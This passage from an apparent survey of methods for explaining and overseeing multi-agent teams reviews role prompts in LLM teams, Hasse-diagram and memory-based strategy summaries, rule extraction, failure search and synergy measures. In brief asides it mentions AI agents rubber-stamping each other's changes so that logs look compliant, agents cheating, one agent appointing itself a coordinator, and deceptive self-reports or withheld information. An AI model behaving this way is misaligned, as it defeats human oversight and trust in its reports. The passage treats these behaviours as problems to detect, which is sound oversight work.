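In one strategy, three models first solve a problem separately and share their solutions. They identify the main claims and assumptions, then agree on a provisional answer and note any remaining disagreements. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the "final auditor", compares the provisional answer with the original solutions and brings back any well-supported claim that the group overlooked. All three models then judge each of these claims before one of them writes the final answer.

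The role came from observed behaviour. The member that reviewed the earlier transcripts concluded that the group had lost something useful in discussion and that one agent had a strength that could prevent this, so it made that strength a role. Both agents were Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the reviewer had given the role to its own model, although the transcripts did not show which model each agent was. This turned an enacted role into a declared one, which the agent might not carry out on the next problem.

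The strategies improved results. In mathematics and physics, Pappu and colleagues' team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its strongest member working alone and 58.7% for that member with about as much computation as the team. Always choosing the best of the three models' separate answers would have given 59.0%, so the discussion must have produced some correct answers that no member had found alone. A separate team, which had the final auditor, averaged 72.8% on questions of knowledge and logic, below the 79.6% that a perfect choice among its members' separate answers would have given. These figures measure whole strategies, and a gain could come from the extra rounds, the shared norms or the final selection of an answer, so they do not establish that any one agent did what its role prompt described.

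Transcripts give more direct evidence. On one competition problem that all three models had initially answered wrongly, o3-mini supplied the central idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the corrected reasoning. Each model played a recognisable part in the solution, but a single transcript cannot show whether the models would play the same parts again, or whether their prompts caused this division of work.

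An experiment based on the auditor's written role could answer both questions. An observer could put a well-supported claim into one of the original solutions, leave it out of the provisional answer and count how often the auditor brings it back. They could then give the auditor's prompt to another model and repeat the test. If the new auditor recovers claims and Gemini-2.5-Flash stops doing so, the prompt is producing the role. If Gemini-2.5-Flash continues without the prompt, the behaviour comes from the model or from its place in the conversation.

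It is especially easy for an agent to appear to fill a review role without checking anything. Suppose a rule requires a second agent's approval for every change to a shared program, and two agents approve each other's changes as soon as they appear. The log would show full compliance, just as it would if both agents had read every change carefully and found nothing wrong. As with the timer, an observer can intervene to tell the two cases apart, here by submitting changes with known faults and counting the rejections. Cursory reviews do occur in practice, as in Shen and colleagues' software teams.

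A detailed log can settle some of these cases without an experiment. If an agent approved a change that was not in its prompt and that it never opened, it did not review the change. But an agent that opened the file may still have approved it without checking anything.

Agents also take on roles that no designer gave them. In the DeepMind experiment, some became auditors of the shared library. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, as Pappu and colleagues recount, one agent issued hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters. There is no role prompt to test in these cases, so an observer has to start from the agents' behaviour. If an agent gives itself a title, the observer has to test that title like any other declared role. An agent that calls itself a coordinator is one only if other agents act on its assignments and would have acted differently without them.

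## How can a team's joint strategy be described?

Each agent's role is only part of a team's strategy. If one robot in a rescue team puts out fires and another treats victims, an overseer also needs to know which jobs the robots do together, which jobs come before others, and what would change their plan. The full joint policy is too long to read, so researchers summarize it or answer particular questions about it.

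### Summaries of a centrally controlled team

A team's strategy is easiest to summarise when a central controller sees the whole environment and chooses every agent's action. In 2022, Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng published a method for summarising such teams with an abstract policy graph. The graph groups all states that share a few yes-or-no features, such as "the fire is out", and shows how likely the team is to move from one group to another.

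The method answers questions about when certain agents do a task, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. For a "when" question, it uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical formulas, to find the shortest condition that separates the states in which the agents do the task from those in which they don't. Suppose two robots lift a beam whenever the fire is out and the victim is safe, whether a door is open or closed. The algorithm merges the open-door and closed-door cases and drops the door from the answer. The method then uses a sentence template to state the remaining condition in ordinary language.

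In 2023 the same researchers extended their work to sequences of tasks. A user might ask whether robot 1 can put out the fire before both robots lift the beam. Gross, Betten and Spieker explain in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the method translates such a question into a formula of probabilistic logic. It then uses model checking, a systematic search through a model of the team's possible behaviour, to check whether the sequence is feasible under the team's policy.

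A decentralised team has no central controller that records every agent's tasks. Each agent's record lists only its own tasks, and there may be no shared clock to align the records. The order of tasks may also vary between runs. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) adapts both the summaries and the answers to decentralised teams.

### Drawing only the order that the records fix

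Their summary is a Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw items when only some pairs have a fixed order. Each node is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it. A path of arrows from one task to another means the first came before the second. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

Suppose two robots have three tasks: put out a fire, treat a victim and lift a beam. In the first run, robot 1's record reads "fire, beam" and robot 2's reads "victim, beam". The algorithm starts with robot 1's record and draws an arrow from the start to the fire and another from the fire to the beam. It then takes robot 2's record and draws an arrow from the start to the victim. The beam already has a node, so the algorithm adds robot 2 to that node's label and draws an arrow from the victim to the beam. The method assumes that agents who share a task complete it at the same moment, so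 a shared task connects their separate records.

In the second run, robot 1 helps treat the victim before it puts out the fire. Robot 2's record gives an arrow from the victim straight to the beam, but robot 1's record already gives a longer path through the fire. The algorithm deletes the direct arrow because it is redundant.

| | Robot 1's record | Robot 2's record | Finished diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
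| First run | fire, beam | victim, beam | start → fire → beam; start → victim → beam |
| Second run | victim, fire, beam | victim, beam | start → victim → fire → beam |

The first diagram leaves the order of the fire and the victim open. A plain list would have to put one of them first, although neither robot's record supports that choice. Diagrams also save space. Seven tasks in no fixed order could happen in 5,040 sequences, but one diagram with eight nodes covers them all. Boggess and colleagues prove that no path in a diagram reverses an agent's own order of tasks, and that every agent's full record appears along some path.

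These guarantees apply to one run at a time. In the second run the victim comes before the fire, but the first run does not support this as a rule. To find the orderings that always hold, an observer has to compare the diagrams from many runs and keep what they share. In both runs, the fire and the victim come before the beam. If robot 1 left the fire until last in a third run, only the victim would come before the beam in all three.

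Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many runs and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. This doesn't work if every run produces a different diagram. In their search-and-rescue test with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The researchers point out that these diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can order the tasks quite differently.

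An arrow also does not mean that one task requires another. Robot 1 may need the fire out before it can reach the beam, or the fire may have been nearer. An observer could test this by preventing robot 1 from putting out the fire and checking whether the robots still lift the beam. The algorithm gives each task a single node, so it suits tasks that happen once. An agent that went from point A to point B and back to A would create a loop, which a Hasse diagram cannot contain.

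### Answers with "must" and "may"

The new method answers "when" questions about a decentralised team using the diagrams of many simulated runs. It finds the node where the agents in question complete the task, then sorts the other nodes by whether their order relative to that node is known. Tasks with no known order become uncertain conditions. The method then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to search for the shortest condition that separates the nodes where these agents complete the task from the other nodes. The sentence template uses "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

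For a "why not" question, the user describes a situation in which the agents did not do the task, and the method looks for what was missing compared with the successful cases. For a "what" question, it lists the tasks that come directly after the one in question and adds the unordered tasks as possibilities. From the first run of the three-task example alone, the answers would be roughly as follows:

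| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 lift the beam? | The fire must be out and the victim must be safe. |
| Why don't they lift it when only the fire is out? | The victim must be safe as well. |
| What do the robots do after treating the victim? | They lift the beam. They may also put out the fire. |

"Must" is too strong a word here because it is based on the same records as the arrows. The records show that the condition held in every recorded instance of the task, but not that the agents would have refused or failed to do the task otherwise. "May" could mean either that the unordered task is a real requirement whose timing the records do not show, or that it has nothing to do with the task in question.

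### Size, running cost and user studies

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four grid-based simulations in which agents see only nearby cells. The agents rescue victims and fight fires, gather food, deliver items in a warehouse, or stand on pressure plates to open doors for one another. The researchers tried two training algorithms, one that shares information between agents during training and one that trains each agent independently. Processing 100 runs took less than a second in every simulation, and so did producing an answer. In theory, the computation needed for an answer grows exponentially with the number of features, so the user has to choose a limited set of relevant ones.

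For comparison, the researchers drew a separate abstract policy graph for each agent, covering all 100 runs, and placed the graphs side by side. They emphasise how much smaller the Hasse diagrams are. But each diagram covers only one run, and a full set of 100 has more nodes than the graphs in every case:

| Simulation | Agents | Tasks | Nodes per Hasse diagram | Nodes in 100 diagrams | Nodes in the separate graphs |
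|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 800 | 534 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1,000 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,274 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 700 | 265 |

The diagrams are therefore a good way to show one run, or a few typical ones, but they do not by themselves summarise the team's whole range of behaviour.

The warehouse is an example of agents sharing few tasks or none. Its diagrams averaged 19 arrows for 19 tasks, as they would if each of the four robots worked through its own list. With almost nothing connecting the lists, the answers to "when" questions contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. They accurately reflect the missing order, but nobody could use an answer with 153 "may" clauses. The robots may still coordinate, for example by keeping out of one another's way, but a summary of completed tasks would not include that.

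In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They got 4.25 out of 6 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The summaries were tables of who did what, with a list of ordering rules for each of the three most frequent plans, so the study tested the diagrams' content but not the drawings themselves. People rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

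In the second study, 21 people used the written answers to predict the behaviour of a rescue team with four agents and four tasks. They did significantly better with the new method on all three kinds of question and rated it higher on all seven qualities. The comparison method explained each agent separately and then merged the explanations, with no mention of uncertainty. This is good evidence that people benefit from information about how the agents' tasks fit together. Both studies recruited through university mailing lists and used short, well-defined tasks, so they do not show how an operator would cope with a large team.

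### Storing whole runs as memories

Wai and colleagues' method, MEASE, works with individual moves instead of tasks. It needs recordings of what every agent did at each moment, but no list of tasks or access to the agents' internals. It stores the recordings in a memory made of templates, extracts the typical moves for each stretch of time and then shortens the result.

The memory has two levels. At the lower level, an event is what all the agents did at one moment, together with the time. The program compares each new event with the stored templates and adds a template if none matches. At the upper level, an episode template represents a whole run. The program stores the order of events by giving the latest event the highest value and earlier events progressively lower values. It compares the new run with the existing episode templates. If the best match is close enough, it adjusts that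 template towards the new run. Otherwise, it stores a new template.

Wai and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of each of four tasks. In one task, Balance, three agents tilt and move a platform to bring a ball to a target. The Balance runs contained 99,964 events, which the memory reduced to 3,883 event templates and 59 episode templates, an average of about 17 runs per episode template. The threshold for matching two runs was only 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern), so runs that share a template may still differ considerably.

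The program retrieves a strategy by dividing the longest possible run into ten intervals and averaging the events in each. Averaging can combine alternative strategies into one. If a team goes north in half of its runs and south in the other half, the average contains both moves and could look like a team that splits up.

The final step keeps only actions that at least M agents take in an interval, and Wai and colleagues set M to 2. It then merges consecutive identical entries and records how often each repeats. In the resulting list for a StarCraft battle with four tanks on each side, the team backs away to the west, spreads out to the north and south, moves west again and then advances. After that, it concentrates its fire on enemy 1, then enemies 4, 2 and 3. A reader can follow this list in a few seconds, whereas the original recordings contain four separate actions for every time-step.

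### What the threshold removes

The threshold M is based on the assumption that important actions are ones that several agents take together. Suppose three tanks advance east while a fourth goes north to find the enemy. With M set to 2, the list contains only "east" and omits the scout's move, even if the attack depends on what the scout finds. Setting M to 1 would include the scout's move but also every stray one, so the summary would be much longer.

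The problem is worse in smaller teams. One of Wai and colleagues' four tasks has only two agents, which must pass through a gap in a barrier together. If M is 2, the rule keeps an action only when both agents take it, so it deletes any moment when one agent moves left to make room for the other on the right.

MEASE also assumes that all agents are of one kind and choose from the same set of actions. In a team of a speaker and a listener, the two might never take the same action, and the list would then be empty. Even when the agents are identical, an entry gives the number of agents that took an action but doesn't identify them, so "two north, two south" could describe a team with fixed positions or one whose members swap places every time.

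The filter can even make an uncoordinated team look coordinated. In the two-door example with separate coins, the agents choose the same door half the time. If each round is its own interval, the filter deletes every round in which they choose different doors, because neither door then has two agents. The remaining list contains only matching choices, just as it would for the pair that shares a coin. Two matching rounds on either side of a mismatch merge into one entry that spans all three rounds, and the only sign of the gap is the entry's repeat count of 2.

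Wai and colleagues' results do not always match the rule they describe. With three agents and M set to 2, at most one action per interval could pass the filter, but their printed strategy for Balance lists up to three. They may have used a lower threshold there or counted actions differently.

### Running the explanation as a strategy

To test fidelity, Wai and colleagues ran ten experiments of 1,000 games each in which the agents carried out the listed actions instead of following the trained policy. They also changed parts of the list to find out which steps mattered.

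| What controlled the agents | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The trained policy | 93.7% | 19.53 |
| The list of actions from MEASE | 93.2% | 19.59 |
| The list, spreading west and north instead of south and north | 88.1% | 19.26 |
| The list, with a later move west changed to north and west | 69.9% | 18.03 |
| The list without the spreading | 19.8% | 14.30 |

In the table, the list's win rate is 93.2%, which is about 99.5% of the original policy's 93.7%. The paper's abstract and conclusion understate this result, giving the explanation's performance as 93% of the policy's. The result probably covers only one of the four tasks. The table doesn't name the task, but the altered steps match the list for the four-tank battle described above.

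An equal win rate does not prove that the list captures the trained agents' strategy. The list sets every action and its time in advance, while a trained agent chooses each action from what it observes. Wai and colleagues classify this battle as having little randomness, so a list that works once will usually work again. If an enemy tank started somewhere else, the trained agents might turn towards it, but agents following the list would still fire at the same targets at the same times.

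In the two-door example, suppose an observer writes down the doors chosen by the pair that shares a coin, then gives two other agents the list to follow. These agents will score 1 in every round, as the original pair did. But the original pair would choose a different sequence the next time they played, because their rule is to follow the coin, and the list does not include that rule.

The altered versions of the timetable have a similar limit. Removing the spreading cut the win rate to 19.8%, so the timetable depends on it, and the spreading is unlikely to be just a product of averaging. But the researchers changed the timetable, not the trained policy, and a policy that reacts to events might recover from a missed step. To test whether the trained team depends on spreading, an observer would have to force its agents to stay together for those few moments and then let them continue as usual.

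A stricter test would compare the list with the policy action by action in situations where the two are likely to differ. An observer could move an enemy, remove one tank or delay another, and count how often the list still predicts what the trained agents do. This would measure how closely the list matches the team's behaviour, whereas the win rate measures only whether following the list is a good way to play.

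Wai and colleagues also showed ten recorded games to 31 people, first without explanations and then with them. The participants rated statements such as "The explanation provided contains accurate information" from 1 to 5. The median scores for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0. The study did not test whether people could answer questions about the team or predict its next move. Like the participants in EMAI's user study, they could judge whether an explanation seemed plausible but could not check whether it was true. Boggess and colleagues' first study is a reason to be cautious about ratings in general, because participants gave clearly better answers with the new summaries than with the old ones but rated both about the same.

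### Decision trees and logic rules

Rules of the form "if this, then do that" include what the agents respond to, which a timetable leaves out. One way to get such rules is to represent each policy as a decision tree, a series of questions about the agent's observation that ends in an action. MAVIPER, published by Stephanie Milani and colleagues in 2022, learns decision-tree policies for multi-agent systems.

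Anyone relying on a decision tree fitted to an existing neural network has to measure how often the two choose the same action. A large tree can also be as hard to follow as a network, and with a set of small trees, the reader still has to work out how the agents' choices combine.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from recorded behaviour. The user first defines the features the rules may use, such as the direction of a shelf or a teammate. Each recorded moment then becomes an example of an action the agent took and others it did not. A program searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the examples.

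The researchers applied this to a warehouse where two robots deliver requested shelves and each sees only a small area around itself. One rule has a robot turn right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies to the east. Another has a robot put down a shelf that nobody has requested if a delivery point lies to the west and its teammate is within one cell to the west. The second rule is more useful for explaining a team because it makes one robot's action depend on where the other is. The robot may be making way for its teammate, but the rule would be the same if it had some other reason.

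The rules are readable, but they fit the behaviour poorly. Veronese and colleagues measure the fit with an activation rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that the rules also recommend in the same situation. In the warehouse, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. The fit was better for loading a shelf than for moving around. The researchers attribute this difference to the many ways robots can combine movements to reach the same place.

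A high activation rate does not guarantee a good explanation. A set of rules that recommended every action in every situation would score 100%, because it would always include the one the agent took. An observer also needs to know how often the rules recommend actions the agent does not take.

Veronese and colleagues also use the rules to compare agents. They define the semantic distance between two sets of rules as 1 minus the share of recommended actions that the sets have in common in the same situation. If one set recommends only "left" and the other recommends "left" and "forward", they share one action out of two, so the distance is 1/2. The distance between the warehouse robots fell during training, which means their rules became more alike.

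In a second test, two defenders tried to stay near a landmark and keep an opponent away from it. The defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the opponent's. The researchers think each defender had probably learned to cover a different landmark. If so, the distance between their rules reflected a division of labour that nobody had assigned. But when rules match so few of an agent's actions, the distance may also be large because the two sets of rules are inaccurate in different ways.

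A small distance is not evidence of coordination either. In the two-door example, both agents follow the rule "A on heads, B on tails", so the distance between them is 0 whether they share a coin or have one each. The warehouse rules also relied little on information about teammates. When Veronese and colleagues scrambled the details about the other robot's position, the activation rate fell less than it did for any other feature. They conclude that this feature could probably be left out. An overseer might instead suspect that the rules had failed to capture how the robots coordinate. Veronese and colleagues did not include a user study because they aimed to replace people's opinions with measurements.

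### Showing a person the team's alternative strategies

A team may have several good strategies, and a person who joins it needs to know which one the others are following. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this by representing the whole team's strategy in each recorded run as a list of numbers, clustering runs with similar lists, and describing each cluster separately. They use a standard statistical test to choose the number of clusters.

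For each cluster, they then look for landmarks, which are states that all the runs in the cluster pass through. In one of their two tasks, a robot and a person in a maze each have to fetch a treasure from behind a door that stays open only while the other stands on a button. The strategies differ in who stands on a button first and who goes for which treasure. A landmark might be the moment when the robot is on a button and the person has a treasure. The researchers show the landmarks as a series of pictures with captions produced using ChatGPT. In the other task, three agents have to cross paths without colliding, and 500 simulated runs fell into three clusters.

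This offers a way to handle 100 runs that have 100 different Hasse diagrams. An observer could group similar runs and keep only the orderings that every run in a group shares, instead of choosing one diagram to represent all 100. Each group would have a short description that holds for all of its runs. The result would depend on how the observer measures similarity, and a rare strategy might be put in the wrong group or merged into a larger one.

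In the user study, people saw landmark pictures, videos that paused at the landmarks, plain videos, or no explanation. They first played one game with the robot, then tried the other strategies under its guidance. Finally, they played with a new robot that chose a strategy at random without announcing it. Pandya and colleagues report that people who saw the landmark explanations explored the range of strategies better and worked more efficiently with the new robot.

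This supports the claim that people can act on a description of a joint strategy, but it is weaker evidence that the description accurately described an opaque agent. In an early trial of the maze, the learned robot policy completed one of the strategies with only 25% of participants. The researchers replaced it with a simple planner that moves from one landmark to the next, so the landmarks described the robot correctly by design. An overseer usually has to describe a policy that someone else trained and cannot replace it with one that fits the explanation.

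### Finding situations where coordination may fail

All these summaries describe what a team usually does, so they may leave out the rare situations in which it fails. Gross and colleagues' method, DisQ, looks for such situations by comparing what the agents expect. It applies to teams trained with a shared reward in which each agent has its own estimate of the value of each action. All the agents will receive the same reward, so they should expect roughly the same total. The method adds up the differences between every pair of agents:

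D(s) = Σ |maxₐ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, a)|

Here s is the starting state, oᵢ is what agent *i* observes and Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward after action a. The sum runs over all pairs of agents. If one agent's estimate is 100 and its only teammate's is 20, D is 80. The researchers calculate D for 25 starting states and set a threshold that about a tenth of states exceed. They then run the team only from states above the threshold, so they avoid simulating many games that are likely to go well.

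In one test, a speaker tells a listener which landmark to approach. Gross and colleagues counted a game as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% for random starting states. For agents trained separately, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 games. An ordinary search for difficult starting states raised the failure rate from 5% to 10.8%, and adding DisQ to the search raised it to 22.7%, or 1,008 failures in 4,444 games.

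The method does not always help. In one version of a game where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, choosing random states with a large D produced fewer failures than choosing states entirely at random. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, choosing states with a large D made no useful difference, because most failures occurred without any large disagreement between the agents. Disagreement may also develop too late for DisQ, which checks only the starting state. In the two-agent version of the landmark game, with agents trained separately, D was large at the start in 22% of failures and became large only later in another 60%.

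A low reward also does not always mean that coordination failed, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. One agent may have played badly. In the two-agent landmark game, agents that had trained separately collided in 48% of failed games and 22% of the others. Coordination problems were therefore more common in failed games, but many of those failures may have had other causes.

The researchers also argue that the gap helps explain why a particular game failed. One of their two examples makes this doubtful. In that game, both agents expected a total of about −40, their estimates differed by 4.5, and the team scored −83. Their shared error was almost ten times their disagreement, so the disagreement was at most a warning sign.

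Agents can also expect the same reward and still fail. When Alice and Bob in Cat & Dog come from pairs with opposite codes, both expect to score 10, so D is 0 even though they lose 10 every time. DisQ compares only the scores the agents expect, so it does not detect the conflict between their codes. Agents that trained together are less likely to have this problem than agents from different teams or companies.

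DisQ needs the agents' value estimates, so an overseer with black-box access cannot use it. A developer with those estimates could use DisQ to test explanations as well as teams. A team may depart from its usual pattern in the starting states DisQ selects, so these states are good for checking whether a timetable or a set of rules still predicts what the agents do.

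## What can messages between language-model agents reveal about the group?

Unlike most teams trained by reinforcement learning, language-model agents leave messages, notes and written reasoning in ordinary language. An observer can read these without access to the agents' internals, and can also question the agents. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that this makes groups of language models unusually easy to interpret for such complex systems. People can understand the language in which the agents interact, even though each agent is opaque.

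### Questioning the agents

Najarro and colleagues describe two sources of evidence that suit groups of language-model agents. The first is an agent's reports about itself, either in its reasoning or when questioned. The second is what agents leave in their shared environment, such as files and records of tool use. An experimenter can also edit an agent's memory file, rerun the group and see what changes.

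Their paper supports its argument with a review of earlier projects and does not test whether agents' answers are accurate. The researchers warn that answers can be deceptive or incomplete, because a model may hide part of its reasoning or tell people what they want to hear. They recommend comparing several kinds of evidence. For example, if an agent reports that it waits for a colleague's results before starting, an observer can delay those results and check whether the agent waits.

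Even an honest agent can report only what it knows. In the DeepMind experiment, 62 of the 100 agents never noticed the cheating, so they would probably have described an honest group. Similarly, an agent in the two-door example may not know whether its partner sees the same coin.

Messages can also misstate or omit what drives an agent. The list of multi-agent failures that *LumiMAS* uses includes "Reasoning-Action Mismatch", in which an agent's behaviour contradicts its stated reasoning, and "Information Withholding", in which an agent fails to share something important. An observer can find a mismatch by comparing the reasoning with the record of actions. Withheld information does not appear in the messages, so to detect it the observer has to know what the agent had seen. Both checks assume that nobody has altered the transcript.

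### Mutual information and synergy

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, as Anthropic's sellers did through public prices. One way to look for such coordination is to measure how much one part of the group's behaviour reveals about another. Mutual information measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The unit is the bit, which is the information in one fair coin flip. If X and Y are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0 bits.

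Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two fair random bits, which means that Y is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match:

| First bit | Second bit | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing the first bit leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that bit alone gives 0 bits of information about Y. The same is true of the second bit. Together they determine Y and give 1 bit of information. This information is called synergy because neither source carries any of it alone. If both sources were copies of Y, each would give 1 bit, but both together would still give only 1. Information that several sources each carry is called redundancy.

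Synergy about a result is not enough to establish coordination, because an uncoordinated pair can have more of it than a coordinated pair. In the two-door example with separate coins, the agents ignore each other, yet their choices carry 1 bit of synergy about the score. With a shared coin, the score is always 1, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and the synergy is 0. A useful test has to compare what the agents do with what they would do without coordinating.

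### A guessing game without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tests whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. In his main experiment, ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

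Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 234. If they all guess 23, the total is 230, and if they all guess 24, it is 240. If the agents always make the same guess as each other, the total will swing between too low and too high without ever reaching 234. They can succeed if six guess 23 and four guess 24, so the group needs its members to behave differently from one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a fictional identity with a name, occupation and personality. In the third condition, the agents had personas and were also told to consider what others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement those.

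His "practical criterion" asks whether the group's total error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do:

S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

V is the group's error in one round and V′ is its error in the next. Xₖ is the difference between agent *k*'s guess and an equal share of the target (23.4 in the example). The sum runs over all agents. A positive S is meant to indicate synergy, but S can be negative even when synergy is present, because the formula subtracts redundant information more than once. For example, if V and two agents' guesses all carry the same bit about V′, S is 1 − 2 = −1.

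A second test measures synergy between pairs of agents, which is the information their two current guesses provide together about their next guesses that neither provides alone. A third measures how much information three agents together provide about the group's next error, and how much more that is than the most informative pair provides.

These quantities are hard to estimate from short games. Riedl sorts each value into high or low, but the values for three agents and the next group error still have 16 possible combinations, more than a 15-round game can include. Chance patterns in so few rounds can look like information. To reduce this bias, he adds half a count to every combination before calculating probabilities, and he repeats the analysis with other estimators and with three categories instead of two.

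He also compares each group with scrambled versions of its own record. One version swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which removes any stable difference between them. Another disrupts the timing. In the main text, he says this version preserves each agent's own dynamics while breaking the alignment between agents, but in the appendix he describes moving short blocks of rounds for all agents together. That also breaks the link between feedback and the next guess, so a group could beat this baseline just because all its members guess lower after hearing "too high". Another baseline corrects for this by subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that all follow the same halving rule.

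### What Riedl found

The three conditions differed in how the agents behaved but not significantly in how often the groups found the target:

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| What three agents reveal about the next group error | About 0 | About 0 | Above 0 |
| What the third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly above 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
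| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that the groups in all three conditions showed synergy, but that only those told to think about others directed it towards the goal. Agents in that condition differed most from one another, and their guesses revealed the most about where the group was heading. The third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so he attributes the groups' stability to agents aligning with the same overall pattern rather than to complex arrangements among three or more.

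The evidence for synergy is much stronger for the whole set of groups than for any one of them. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant, so it must reflect small differences spread over many groups. An overseer with one transcript from one team could not rely on this test.

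The results for pairs also depend on the baseline. With three categories and a simple correction for trends over time, the plain and persona conditions passed the test and the third condition did not (p = 0.991). With the simulated halving agents as the baseline, only the third condition passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this baseline stricter and attributes the third condition's earlier failure to sparse data. That explanation is plausible, but the difference between the conditions is less certain than the main results suggest.

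The link with success is also weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, although groups with more of both did better. Riedl suggests that a group needs redundancy to stay aligned on a goal and synergy to divide the work.

### Detecting coordination without learning the strategy

A positive result does not reveal the agents' strategy. Mutual information depends only on how often values occur together, so renaming the values does not change it. In Cat & Dog, the codes "light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both give exactly 1 bit about the animal when each animal is equally likely. The measure would show that the light carries information but not which code the players use. Riedl also makes no claim about causes beyond the order of events, so his measures do not establish that one agent responded to another.

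Simpler counts can reveal more of the strategy. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and language models in the same guessing game. When groups of 10–17 people learned the size of their error, 19% of the players kept the same number for an entire game. This makes the task easier for the others, because fewer guesses are changing at once. No language-model player did this in any condition. The models changed their guesses much more often and usually overcorrected after an error, whereas people usually undercorrected.

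This difference persisted even when the models performed well. In groups of two or three that were told only "too high" or "too low", DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned before answering took 6.72 rounds on average, compared with 9.29 for people. Someone looking only at the scores would not have known that the two kinds of group were playing differently.

### Convergence and influence in discussions

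When agents exchange messages, an observer can measure how the messages change. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, ran 7,500 discussions in groups of two, three or five language models, producing about 125,000 utterances. Each group had to agree on a short thematic label for an online comment. Every model proposed a label, revised it over one to five rounds after reading one-sentence summaries of earlier turns, and gave a final version. The researchers used only the text of the discussions.

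The study measured convergence in wording with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share. For five models with the most formal instructions, the final overlap averaged 0.62 after one round of discussion, 0.72 after four and 0.71 after five. The study also measured how assertive the messages sounded by subtracting the number of hedging words from the number of words expressing certainty, then dividing by the number of words in the message. A 20-word message with "clearly", "must" and "might" would score (2 − 1)/20, or 0.05. All the models became more assertive over the rounds, but this does not mean that they became more accurate.

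To measure convergence in meaning, Parfenova and colleagues used a separate model to turn each label into a list of numbers, so that similar labels had similar lists. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the labels vary. The dimension fell from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five and from 7.94 to 0.64 in groups of three, but only from 13.55 to 13.11 in groups of two. Points along a line have a dimension of 1, so the values below 1 probably reflect many nearly identical labels.

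Agents can lose detail as they reach agreement. In one discussion, the first labels included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Misguided Compassion" and "Compassion Fatigue & Blaming Policy". All five models ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The researchers consider this a loss of distinct themes. In another discussion, the group settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the main point of the original labels. The convergence scores rose in both cases, so an observer had to read the labels to tell whether the discussion had helped.

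The researchers also tried to measure who influenced whom by comparing each model's label with the other models' labels from the previous round. They describe Gemma and Llama 3.3 as anchors that shaped other models' labels, and DeepSeek as absorbing its peers' ideas. But two models may produce similar labels because they read the same comment or both followed a third model. A direct test of influence would replace one model's message with a different label, keep everything else the same, and check whether the other models' next labels move towards the replacement.

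### Which agent caused the failure, and when?

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent caused a failed run and at which step. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark Who&When, a starting point for this research, contains 184 failures. Its labels identify each failure's decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Zhang and colleagues assume that every action after the correction would also be correct. This is optimistic, because a later agent might make a new mistake in an actual rerun.

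Three experts together spent 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent responsible, and reading it one step at a time worked best for finding the step where it went wrong. Accuracy on steps was low overall and close to zero for the longest logs. The methods were more useful across many runs, because all three methods correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often.

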